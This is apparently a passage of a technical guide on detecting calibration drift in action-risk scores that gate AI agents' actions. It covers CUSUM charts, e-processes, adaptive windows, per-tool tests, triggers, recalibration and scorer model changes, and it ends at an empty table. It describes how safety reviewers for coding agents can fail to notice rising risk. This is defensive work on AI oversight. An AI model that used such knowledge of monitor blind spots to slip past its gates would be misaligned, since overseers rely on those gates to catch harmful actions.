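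Suppose a grading model marks 0.55% of the example company's 18,000 unaudited actions as harmful in one week. It also marks 11 of the 2,000 audited actions as harmful, but the auditors find that six are. The correction is (6 − 11)/2,000, or −0.25 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 0.55% to 0.30%. Even a badly biased grader doesn't bias the estimate, because the auditors' labels measure the grader's bias each week.

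An accurate grader makes the estimate more precise. If the grader catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful, 2,000 audits with the grader are about as precise as 3,500 without it. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless actions, using its labels at full weight makes the estimate less precise than the audit alone, because its mistakes are then as common as harmful actions. The method therefore includes a weight that can reduce how much the estimate relies on the grader.

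Zhang and colleagues' alarm tracks the average risk since launch, so it reacts slowly when risk rises late in a long deployment. Suppose the harm rate stays at 0.3% for a year and then doubles, and the operator tolerates an average of up to 0.35%. Even if the operator knew every outcome, the average would take 11 weeks to pass that limit.

### Counting harmful actions each week

The most direct test of calibration compares the number of harmful actions found in each week's audit with the number the scores predicted. The invented company expects six a week. If the scores are calibrated and harmful actions occur independently, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding 12 or more is about 0.02.

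An alarm at 12 may therefore seem cautious, but the company checks 52 times a year. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.020)⁵² ≈ 0.65.

Raising the limit to 15 reduces the yearly probability of a false alarm to about 7%. But if the risk doubles, the chance of finding at least 15 harmful actions in a given week is only 23%, so the alarm takes 4.4 weeks on average. The company would ignore three consecutive weeks with 11, 13 and 12 harmful actions, although together they are much stronger evidence of increased risk than any one of them.

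The calculation also assumes that harmful actions occur independently. If each mistaken run produced two harmful actions, the probability of finding 12 or more would rise from 2% to 8%. Counting harmful runs instead of harmful actions reduces this problem.

### A running sum for a doubling of risk

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the company compares how probable the count x would be if the risk had doubled with how probable it would be if nothing had changed. For Poisson counts with means of 12 and 6, the logarithm of that ratio is

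x ln 2 − 6 = 0.693x − 6.

The company adds this number to a running total and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.693xₜ − 6).

Before drift, the average step is 0.693 × 6 − 6, or −1.8, so the total stays close to zero. After the risk doubles, the average step is +2.3. The reset keeps months of good results from offsetting the first signs of increased risk. In this example, the company sets the alarm at 5, and the risk doubles at the start of week 3.

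| Week | Harmful actions found | Step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 10 | +0.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 13 | +3.0 | 5.6 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 5, although no week reached the single-week limit of 15. On average, this chart detects a doubling in about three weeks and gives a false alarm about once in 14 years. The single-week limit gives false alarms at nearly the same rate but takes almost 50% longer to detect a doubling.

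In practice the expected number varies from week to week, so the company should replace the 6 in the formula with the sum of the scores of the actions it audited that week. This also adjusts for changes in the mix of actions that the scores already reflect. If auditors sample risky actions more heavily, the calculation has to account for the sampling plan.

A CUSUM is tuned to a particular size of change. This one tends to rise only if the O:E ratio is above 1.44, so it would usually be slow to detect a 30% rise in risk. A chart tuned to a 50% rise would use steps of 0.405x − 3. A second chart with steps of 3 − 0.693x would detect a halving of risk, which matters less for safety but can show that some reviews are unnecessary.

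Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated model that predicts blood pressure. At the 30th patient, they changed both the average of one input and the relationship between inputs and outcome. CUSUM charts of the two inputs and the prediction errors raised an alarm at the 35th patient. The delay was short because every patient supplied a blood pressure reading, whereas an agent operator may need to audit hundreds of actions to find a harmful one.

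### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the sample size in advance. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who checks calibration every day and reacts to any p-value below 0.05 will almost certainly get false alarms within a year. E-processes, which are easiest to understand as bets, avoid this problem.

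Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets every week that the risk of harm has doubled. If the auditors find x harmful actions, the bettor's money changes by a factor of

2ˣ × e⁻⁶,

which is the probability of x if the risk has doubled, divided by its probability if the score is calibrated. Finding 12 harmful actions multiplies the money by about 10, and finding 6 multiplies it by 0.16. If the score is calibrated, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

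A weekly factor like this is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The product of successive weekly factors is an e-process. When each bet is exactly fair, it is also called a test martingale. Ville's inequality limits how often such a process can mislead:

P(the bettor's money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

If a bettor who starts a fair game with $1 had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, they could plan to stop there and expect to finish with more than $1. No stopping plan can do that in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however often they check and however long the deployment lasts. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that an operator can switch from p-values to e-values without changing the calibration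 measure or the hypothesis.

Late labels weaken the guarantee. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying e-values is no longer valid when forecasts look more than one step ahead. The invented company has the same problem, because it makes about four weeks of predictions before the first week's labels are final. If one compromised tool caused harm throughout those weeks, the four bets would win together, and multiplying them would count the same bad luck several times. Valid alternatives exist but can make the test much less sensitive.

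### Why a long quiet period slows a test

The bettor and the CUSUM use the same weekly evidence, but the bettor's money never resets. In each calibrated week, the logarithm of that money falls by 1.8 on average. After a year it is about −96, so the bettor has almost nothing left. If the risk then doubles, the logarithm rises by 2.3 a week and takes about 43 weeks to climb from −96 to 3.0, the logarithm of 20. A bettor who started with $1 on the day of the change would need about two weeks.

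Since nobody knows when drift will begin, one solution is to start a new bet every week and divide the initial dollar among them. Farran gives the bet that starts at step τ a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), so the shares add up to 1 over an unlimited period. In the invented deployment, the bet that starts in week 53 gets about 1/2,900 of the dollar. It must grow about 57,000-fold to bring the total to $20, which takes roughly five weeks. With the dollar split this way, the total reaches $20 about three weeks later than with a perfectly timed bet, but 38 weeks sooner than with a single bet from launch.

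Restarting without splitting the dollar detects drift sooner but gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds together separate $1 bets, one for each possible start. If the alarm threshold is c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps, but a false alarm will eventually happen. A CUSUM gives the same kind of guarantee. For a gate that will run for years, a known average rate of false alarms is often acceptable in exchange for a shorter delay.

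Farran's full method, PITMonitor, slows down for another reason. It calculates where each outcome fell within the predicted distribution, ranks that value among all earlier ones, and bets that the ranks will cluster, using a histogram of past results to decide where to bet. After a long stable period, the histogram is nearly flat and takes many new cases to change. Meanwhile, cases from after the change join the comparison group and begin to look normal. Farran suggests using fewer histogram bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

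PITMonitor also detects change rather than miscalibration, so it would not raise an alarm for a score that has underestimated risk by half ever since launch. It might, however, raise one when a score improves.

### Finding out what changed

A change in the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio doesn't show whether every action has become riskier or the scores have become worse at separating risky actions from safe ones. *Validation is not enough* recommends tracking the calibration slope or intercept over a moving window, and notes that these checks are still possible with partial or delayed labels.

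Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses the example of a model that predicts which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more homeowners repay early, but the model may still correctly rank them by how likely they are to do so. Xu therefore tests the number of early repayments separately from which borrowers made them.

A small example with agent actions shows how this works. Three actions have odds of harm in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and auditors find that exactly one was harmful. If the scores have the right slope, the probabilities that it was the first, second or third action are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Doubling all the odds changes the ratio to 2 : 4 : 8 and leaves these probabilities the same. If the slope has fallen to 0.5, the ratio becomes 1 : 1.4 : 2 and the probabilities become 23%, 32% and 45%. In general, if m actions in a group were harmful,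 the probability that they were the particular set S is

P(S | m) = exp(β × sum of logit scores in S) / Z,

where β is the slope and Z adds up the same expression over all sets of m actions. The overall level of risk has cancelled out.

Xu applied the method to 1.3 million American mortgages, using one model retrained every January and another left unchanged. In data from January 2016 to August 2025, the test of the overall level crossed its alarm threshold for both models in January 2018. The test for a slope below a fixed limit never raised an alarm for either. A third test, which compares slope estimates from different starting dates, detected a fall in the unchanged model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. This third test guarantees only an average of at least 20 months between false alarms.

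The study also shows why the AUC is a poor signal of drift. Xu simulated outcomes with a fixed slope, keeping the actual loans and the actual number of repayments each month. These simulations reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC between 2004 and 2015, so most of the movement on a manager's chart can be explained without a change in the model's slope.

An agent operator would have far less data. Xu monitored 20,000 loans a month. In the earlier data, about 1.5% of loans were repaid early each month, which implies around 300 early repayments. The invented company's auditors find about 26 harmful actions a month, so a test of the slope would take much longer to reach the same precision.

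*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a change in the mix of cases from a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The method gives each new case a conformal p-value, the share of cases, including the new one, that are at least as strange as it. If a model predicts a number, strangeness can be the size of its error. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A betting process then multiplies its money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. If strange cases keep arriving, p stays near 0, and a bet with ε = −1 grows by almost half each time.

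An ordinary version of this test would raise an alarm if the mix of actions changed, even if the predictions were still good. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to past cases that resemble current ones. If deletions have gone from 10% to 40% of an agent's actions, each past deletion gets a weight of 4 and every other past action a weight of 2/3. A separate test checks only the inputs, and the two results together suggest what has changed.

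| Test of inputs alone | Weighted test of errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in the mix that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Cases too unfamiliar for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | A changed link between inputs and outcomes |

Using data on Americans' medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of cases after the 500th of 3,000. The change did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable, so the ordinary test's alarm was unnecessary, and the weighted test raised none. When both tests raise an alarm, the cause is less certain, because the link between inputs and outcomes may have changed at the same time as the mix.

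The method is harder to apply to agents because it needs an outcome for every case it tests, so an operator could run it only on audited actions. Its guarantee also requires that the order of past cases give no extra information about the next one. Successive calls in one agent run can easily violate this, since a call to list files often precedes a call to delete them.

### Calibration curves with adaptive windows

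Davis and colleagues, whose comparison of kidney-injury models showed how differently algorithms drift, built a detector that also selects data for repairing the model. *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* calls the detector's central component a dynamic calibration curve. This curve changes a little with every new outcome, while an ordinary calibration curve describes a fixed set of past cases.

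The simplest possible version uses the two-parameter curve from the definition of calibration slope, logit(p) = a + b × logit(score). After each labelled action, the operator makes a small correction in the direction that reduces the prediction error:

a ← a + η(y − p)
b ← b + η(y − p) × logit(score)

Here y is the label, 1 or 0 as before, and η sets the size of the correction. If p is 0.3%, each harmless action lowers a by 0.003η and each harmful one raises it by 0.997η. These corrections cancel out when three actions in 1,000 are harmful. If harm becomes more common, the upward corrections outweigh the downward ones and the curve rises above the scores. Davis and colleagues optimized this kind of step-by-step updating for their curves.

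The detector then measures the gap between the scores and the curve and uses an adaptive window to check whether the gap has increased. *A survey on detecting healthcare concept drift in AI/ML models* describes the best-known method of this type, ADWIN. ADWIN splits the recent data into an older and a newer part in every possible way and compares the average errors of the two parts. If the averages for any split differ by more than a statistical limit, ADWIN drops the oldest data. The window therefore grows during stable periods and shrinks after a change.

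The recent cases that remain in the window can be used directly to update the model. The system detected calibration drift accurately in Davis and colleagues' simulations and in case studies on clinical data. In the simulations, the windows it selected consisted mainly of data from after the drift began. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the team worked, describes the system as computationally efficient and able to work with any prediction model.

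Rare harm is a serious obstacle to using the same design for agents. ADWIN's usual limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the data could be as variable as possible. With that limit, distinguishing an average of 0.3% from 0.6% with 95% confidence requires nearly half a million labelled actions on each side of even a single split. The invented company would need more than nine years of audits. A limit based on the observed variance requires far fewer labelled actions, so the choice of formula matters much more here than for kidney injury, which affected 6% to 8% of patients.

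Fixed windows have a simpler version of the same problem. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* explains that short windows follow changes quickly but may contain too few cases, while long ones may respond too slowly. The paper uses a window of 2,000 COVID-19 patients to update its survival models. A window of 2,000 audited agent actions would contain only about six harmful ones.

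### Comparing detectors by delay and false alarms

A detector's speed is hard to judge without its false alarm rate. In Farran's benchmark, a neural network made predictions on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows how three detectors performed. The delay is the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, excluding streams with an earlier false alarm.

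| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change everywhere | Delay, change spreading from part of the input range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 115 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 70 |

The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, seems fastest, but it had already given a false alarm in nearly every stream. Farran ran it with the software's default settings, so the result mainly shows the danger of using defaults without testing them on stable data.

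ADWIN beat PITMonitor on every measure in the table. Farran argues for PITMonitor on the grounds that its false alarm rate stays below 5% however long it runs, while ADWIN's guarantee covers only one window at a time, so its false alarms can accumulate. That advantage wouldn't appear in a test with only 2,500 stable cases, but it could matter to an operator who plans to run a gate for years. PITMonitor's long delay when only part of the input range changes is still a serious drawback, because agent drift may often begin with one tool or one team.

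Prinster and colleagues compared their weighted test with an older method that tracked the error rate directly, using the same 1% lifetime limit on false alarms for both. Across three data sets, the weighted test detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while the older method took 537 to 803. The outcomes in these data sets were numbers, such as medical costs or bicycle rentals, and every case had a label, so neither range is a forecast of how many cases detection would take when harm is rare.

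At the invented company, a doubling of risk causes $12,000 in extra harm each week, so the CUSUM's three-week delay costs about $36,000. The auditors' 30-day wait for final labels costs another $51,000, so discovering harm faster would save more than improving the detector.

*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that the best balance between detection delay and false alarms does not guarantee the best predictions, and that no single fixed threshold is best everywhere. In its example with airline data, varying the threshold over time reduced alarms from 36 to 3 and raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Each alarm in that example triggered a model update, so unnecessary alarms did direct harm. A false alarm that triggers only extra audits does much less harm.

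Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes that drift can come from the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, its users' feedback or its safety policy. Xie suggests that operators monitor measures such as calibration, human corrections and subgroup error rates.

### Errors that cancel between tools

Suppose the invented company expects six harmful actions each week, four file edits and two messages to outside services. A new model then makes edits half as risky and messages twice as risky, so auditors will find about two harmful edits and four harmful messages. The total is still six, so the overall O:E ratio stays at 1, but the ratio for messages is 2. If a leaked message costs the company far more than a bad edit, its losses could rise sharply without triggering an alarm.

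Testing each tool separately would reveal the change but raise the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Limiting each test to a 0.5% chance keeps the overall chance below 5% but makes every test slower to detect a real change.

E-processes offer another option. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* explains that the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even when they depend on one another. An operator can therefore average the results for ten tools and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20, without any further correction. But if only one tool has drifted and the other nine results are close to zero, that tool's result still has to reach about 200 to raise the alarm. Averaging helps when several tools drift together, as they might after a change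 of model.

The rarity of harmful actions usually slows these tests more than the correction does. The table shows roughly how long a test takes to detect a doubling of risk, assuming the test and the drift start at the same time.

| Harmful actions expected in each week's audit | One group, alarm at 20 | One of ten groups, alarm at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1 | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
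| 0.25 | 31 weeks | 55 weeks |

Testing every combination of tool, team and task would therefore produce many tests that would have almost no chance of detecting anything. It is more practical to test all actions together and add separate tests for a few groups chosen in advance because their harm would be especially severe, such as payments, outside messages and irreversible deletions. Auditing those groups more heavily also speeds up detection. Raising the expected number of harmful actions found from 0.25 to 1 a week cuts the delay in the table from 55 weeks to 14.

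## Setting triggers and choosing the response

A detector can show that an action-risk score has drifted, but the gate keeps making the same decisions until someone responds. If the operator waits for an alarm before discussing how to respond, more harmful actions get through in the meantime. A trigger avoids that delay. It is a condition, written in advance, that requires the operator to investigate, tighten the gate or update the score when it is met.

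### Calendar, event and evidence triggers

A calendar trigger applies on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter. An event trigger applies when there is a change that affects risk, such as a change to the agents' model, the scoring model, a tool or the group of users. An evidence trigger applies when a detector's reading crosses its limit.

The invented company needs all three. Its CUSUM chart detects a doubling of risk in about three weeks but is slow to notice a 30% rise. A quarterly review is better at finding smaller changes, because it covers about 26,000 audited actions and 78 expected harmful ones. If the score is calibrated, chance alone will push the quarterly O:E ratio above 1.3 less than once in 100 quarters. The review can also find a score that has been wrong since launch. But it would be too slow on its own, because the next review would come an average of six or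 seven weeks after a sudden doubling.

Event triggers matter most in the first month after a change, when the company has no final labels for the new actions. But such changes are frequent. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five active versions of Claude Opus alone, so the automatic response to a new agent model should be modest, such as a month of extra audits.

*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The developers plan to retrain it every six months, and immediately if any of four accuracy measures misses its target. A new version replaces the old one only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high as the old version's.

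Two details of this plan would not suit a risk gate. It sets its targets at the level the tool reached in its latest monitoring data, which leaves little room for chance variation. And because the AUC doesn't reveal miscalibration, a new action-risk score should also have to pass a check of its O:E ratio.

### Updating on a schedule or on evidence

A team can check a score on a fixed schedule without also changing it on that schedule. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, compared three policies for clinical models: never updating, refitting completely every year, and using a statistical test to decide whether to update and how much to change. The test usually led to occasional recalibration, and this policy produced better-calibrated predictions than either of the others.

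One likely reason is that a full refit re-estimates every coefficient, which adds chance errors even when only the base rate has changed. The team's earlier test, in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019), accounts for this risk by allowing for the size of the new sample. In the 2020 comparison, logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks also needed different updates at different times, so an operator who changes the type of scorer can't assume that the old update schedule still fits.

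*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tested five strategies for updating a model that predicts survival after lung transplants, checking the model every one, two, four or eight quarters. One strategy used a procedure that could leave the model alone, recalibrate it or refit it. This procedure recommended no update in 12 of 24 checks when it used only the latest quarter's data, and in 16 of 24 when it used two or four quarters. It is therefore normal for a quarterly check to end in no change.

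More frequent updates can help when outcomes arrive quickly. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of retraining. Without updates, the model's calibration error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024 on the paper's scale. Weekly retraining had the lowest average error, 2.57, but monthly retraining was almost as good at 2.73. An emergency department knows within hours whether it has admitted a child, so it can retrain weekly on complete outcomes, while the invented company's labels would be at least a month old.

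Tanner et al. (2024) compared proactive and reactive updating of a cystic fibrosis survival model over ten years. Both gave better calibration and discrimination than not updating the model. The choice between them may matter less than having some regular updating procedure.

### COVID-19 models that updated themselves

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a fully automatic evidence trigger. The researchers took the records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from 12 hospitals around New York, fitted three types of model to patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, and simulated the models' use until April 2022. Mortality within 28 days fell from 23% in the early data to 11% in the later data, so the original models came to overestimate the risk of death.

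The system checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, moving it forward 500 patients at a time. It measured the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and a smoothed estimate of the observed frequency, and updated the model if the gap exceeded 0.03. For the hospitals' own survival calculator, the overall gap was 0.119 without updates and 0.016 with them. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.758 and 0.755.

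The updates also improved simulated decisions, making the models' net benefit generally positive. Without updates, all three models had a negative net benefit across a wide range of thresholds, so doctors would have done better to ignore the models.

To make the test realistic, the researchers waited 28 days for each outcome before using it. They criticize Schnellinger and colleagues' approach for using outcomes that would not yet have been available, and found that this made updating look more effective than it would be in practice. An agent operator who tests a trigger on old logs should likewise hide each label until the date auditors would have finalized it.

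The design is useful for agents, but the 0.03 limit is too loose. If 0.3% of actions are harmful, scoring every action zero gives an average gap of only 0.003, a tenth of the limit. The researchers chose their limit by testing which settings performed best, and note that an error of one or two percentage points might not change any decision about a patient. For an action near a 1% threshold, an error of that size could easily change the gate's decision.

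### Setting the limit by the cost of wrong decisions

With enough labels, an O:E ratio of 1.05 becomes statistically significant even if recalibration would barely change the gate's decisions. *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines to Improve the Clinical Utility* (Russell, 2020) starts from the premise that a patient's decision may depend only on whether the estimated risk is above a critical threshold. The same is true of a gate's decision about an action.

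The cost of drift can therefore be calculated from the actions whose score and true risk p are on opposite sides of the threshold C/H:

cost of wrong decisions = Σ |pH − C|, summed over those actions.

Suppose that of the invented company's 20,000 unreviewed weekly actions, 15,000 score 0.1% and 5,000 score 0.9%. Another 500 actions score 4% and go to review. A review costs $2, a harmful event costs $200, and review always stops the harm. The table shows what happens if all risks change by the same factor but the scores don't change.

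| O:E ratio | True risk of actions scored 0.9% | Change in weekly harm let through | Weekly cost of wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45% | −$6,000 | $0 |
| 1.1 | 0.99% | +$1,200 | $0 |
| 1.3 | 1.17% | +$3,600 | $1,700 |
| 1.5 | 1.35% | +$6,000 | $3,500 |
| 2 | 1.8% | +$12,000 | $8,000 |

When risk doubles, recalibration can save only $8,000 of the extra $12,000, because the company would spend $10,000 on 5,000 more reviews to prevent $18,000 of harm. The actions scored 0.1% would still be too safe to justify a review.

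The company can now choose a limit for the O:E ratio. If an investigation and correction cost $20,000 and the correction lasts 13 weeks, it has to save at least $1,540 a week to break even. In this example, the savings reach that level at a ratio of about 1.28. If the response costs $5,000, the limit falls to 1.15.

Uncertainty about the ratio can be a reason to act sooner. Suppose the company estimates 1.3 but thinks the true ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.7. Wrong decisions would cost nothing in the first case and $5,300 a week in the second, so the expected cost is $2,650 a week. That is more than the $1,700 a week for a ratio known to be 1.3. If the company waited for statistical significance, it would ignore this difference.

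A large, easily detected shift may also need no change to the gate. Suppose the risk of the actions scored 0.1% triples to 0.3%, and nothing else changes. The overall O:E ratio rises to 1.5, as in the fourth row of the table. But reviewing one of these actions would cost $2 and prevent an average of only $0.60 in harm, so the gate should keep letting them through. The company should still investigate why harm has risen by $6,000 a week, because it may be able to fix the agent or the tool.

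How far a score is from the threshold depends on what the action could damage. A score of 0.1% is far below the 1% threshold, but it is ten times the 0.01% threshold for a deletion that could cost $20,000. The company therefore needs to do this calculation separately for its most severe side-effect classes.

### The case against automatic recalibration

Once the loss from miscalibration passes the limit, one response is to multiply the predicted odds by the factor that brings the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio back to 1. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review of research on diabetic kidney disease, recommends recalibrating in steps when a model crosses a preset limit, beginning with the intercept and slope. In *Against reflexive recalibration* (*Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, 2025), Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues object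 to recalibrating before anyone has looked for the cause.

Their main example is a model built at Hospital A to predict whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated and recalibrates it to local data. The miscalibration arose because the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumors differently. Hospital B can't tell from the calibration data alone whether the recalibrated model is better.

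| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's method is typical and B's is unusual | Original model in most hospitals |
| Hospital B's method is typical and A's is unusual | Recalibrated model in most hospitals |
| Both methods are common | Whichever version matches the hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | A third version is needed as well |
| Hospital B is about to adopt A's method | Original model, even at Hospital B |

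Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that using the recalibrated model would probably cause outright harm in the first and last situations. The first is less of a concern for a company that corrects a score only for its own agents, because the harm comes from using the correction elsewhere. That situation would matter to a vendor that used one customer's data to update every customer's gate.

The last situation is a more common danger for agents. Suppose a faulty update to an email tool doubles the risk of sending messages to the wrong people, and the tool's maker releases a fix a week later. If the company responded to the faulty update by permanently doubling its estimated odds of error for every message, its scores will be too high once the fix arrives.

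Recalibration can also hide a measurement problem. If auditors have changed what they count as harm, the company should relabel the old cases or return to the old definition. If a faulty field has stopped the scorer from recognizing deletions, the company should repair the field, because raising every score would correct only the average.

Knowing the cause can also help in other settings. Swaminathan and colleagues describe prostate biopsy models in which a family history of cancer had a stronger effect in ordinary clinics than in research studies. Researchers recorded even minor cases in distant relatives, while clinics recorded only remarkable ones. *Against reflexive recalibration* also cites a delirium model that overestimated risk in a multinational study, possibly because of differences in intensive-care admission and sedation. A hospital can check for such differences before it adopts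 a model.

How the score's performance has changed may also indicate the cause. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes two cases. If the features cause the outcome, a change in the mix of cases affects discrimination but not calibration. If the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, it affects calibration but not discrimination.

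A score based on an action's tool and target is mostly in the first group. If the score was calibrated for every combination of features at launch and its O:E ratio has since moved, a new mix of actions probably isn't the cause. A detector of hidden instructions is in the second group, because the instructions cause the odd behavior it detects. An increase in attacks could make the detector underestimate risk even if it still detected attacks as well as before.

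Updating also carries risks. In the simulation of intensive-care models described earlier, retraining reduced specificity, and HealthDay (2023) reports that no updating approach worked in every scenario.

### Protective steps during the investigation

Applied strictly, this argument would be dangerous for a gate, because an investigation might take a month, and at $8,000 a week the wrong decisions would cost more than $30,000 in that time. Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration after an investigation. They acknowledge that time, data and expertise are limited, and say that even a partial understanding of the cause can support an informed adjustment.

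An operator can resolve the conflict by taking protective steps as soon as the trigger condition is met and delaying the permanent correction. The operator can reverse the protective steps within minutes. The permanent correction waits until the investigation has identified the cause, or at least ruled out a measurement fault and a temporary problem.

Lowering the review threshold is the simplest protective step. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% sends an action scored 0.9% to review, just as doubling its score would. But lowering the threshold leaves the scores unchanged, so the company can still compare them with the launch baseline.

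Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they are perfect, the lower threshold saves $8,000 a week when the doubling is real and wastes $1,000 when the alarm is false, so the company should lower it even if the chance that the alarm is real seems to be only one in nine. If reviewers catch 70% of harmful actions, the saving falls to $2,600 and the waste rises to $3,700, so the company should be at least 59% sure. If they catch less than about 56%, the extra reviews aren't worth their cost even when risk has doubled.

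The lower threshold would also raise the number of reviews from 500 to 5,500 a week, which could tire the reviewers. It is usually better to lower the threshold only for the tool or team where auditors found the extra harm. If that tool can cause severe damage, pausing it is safer because the company doesn't have to depend on tired reviewers, though it loses the work the tool would have done.

More audits shorten the investigation, although they don't stop harm themselves. Lowering the review threshold hides outcomes in the score range the company most needs to study, so the audits should include a random sample of the newly reviewed actions.

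Coding agents already have some automatic safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts an agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Anthropic's Claude Code denies an action if its server-side check returns no verdict. These rules protect against an agent that keeps attempting denied actions or a reviewer that stops working. They would not detect a reviewer that had begun to underestimate risk, because it would deny fewer actions.

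For that reason, an operator shouldn't treat a gate that rarely triggers as proof that the danger has passed. Suppose the company wants the upper 95% limit of the O:E ratio to be below 1.5 before it ends a protective step. If the true ratio is 1, its audits must find about 24 harmful actions, which takes two weeks at double the usual audit rate. With the 30-day wait for final labels, the protective step will last about six weeks even if the first repair works.

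### When the scoring model changes

Many gates get their scores or verdicts from a general-purpose language model run by another company. When that company retires the model, the operator has to replace the scorer, even if its scores are well calibrated. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialized versions, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It also reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and requests to a Claude model fail once it is retired. It announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30.

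Sixty days is a short time to calibrate a new scorer on new actions. If the invented company started on the day of the notice, it would have final labels only for actions from the first 30 days. At its usual audit rate, these would include about 26 harmful actions, and the O:E ratio could be off by nearly 40% by chance alone.

The company could test the new scoring model faster on old actions that auditors have already labelled, such as the 26,000 in its baseline report, because it wouldn't have to wait for outcomes. It should add labelled actions from above the old threshold, because the new model may score some of them below that threshold. This method doesn't work for a new agent model, which may propose actions unlike those in the records.

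A stronger scoring model also needs a new calibration map. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding the user's intent. But a and b in Platt scaling are fitted to the old model's raw scores, so a new model could rank actions better and still give wrong probabilities when its scores are converted with the old values.

The scoring model can also change without a retirement notice. In March, Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that auto mode's classifier appeared to use Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the default is Sonnet 5, and Claude Code may use another model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Users of recent versions can also choose the classifier model. Two sessions on the same day may therefore use different scoring models.

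OpenAI's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a change to Codex that month replaced the fixed model name with a general label controlled by remote settings. OpenAI can change the model behind this label without changing the name. OpenAI's release notes (2026) then announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on August 31 for users signed in through ChatGPT but remain available through the API.

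An operator can detect unannounced changes to the scorer by logging which model produced each score, if the provider discloses it, and by rescoring a fixed set of recorded actions each day. The daily rescoring needs no new labels, and if the scores move by more than their usual variation, something in the scorer has changed.

Changes to settings and prompts can have the same effect. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the October 2026 version of its API. This could change the raw score if a scorer calculates it by asking a model the same question several times and taking the share of "harmful" answers.

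Vaughan's *When Policies Change Probabilities* describes an experiment by Kudum and colleagues on four language models that reviewed code. The researchers kept the code and evidence the same, but changed the prompt to say that wrongly accepting bad code was ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting good code. The models' average estimates of the probability of failure changed by 0.1 to 9.6 percentage points. Even the model with the smallest average change gave exactly the same estimate under both prompts only 11.5% of the time.

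A change in costs should affect the threshold, not the estimated probability. The size of the effect may differ for agent actions, but the result is a good reason to keep costs out of the scorer's prompt and apply the threshold in ordinary software. It also means rewording the prompt should count as an event trigger.

### Triggers for the invented company

Each trigger needs one owner who can take the immediate step without waiting for a meeting. The invented company might adopt the following list.

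| Condition | Evidence needed | Immediate step | Owner | Condition for standing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
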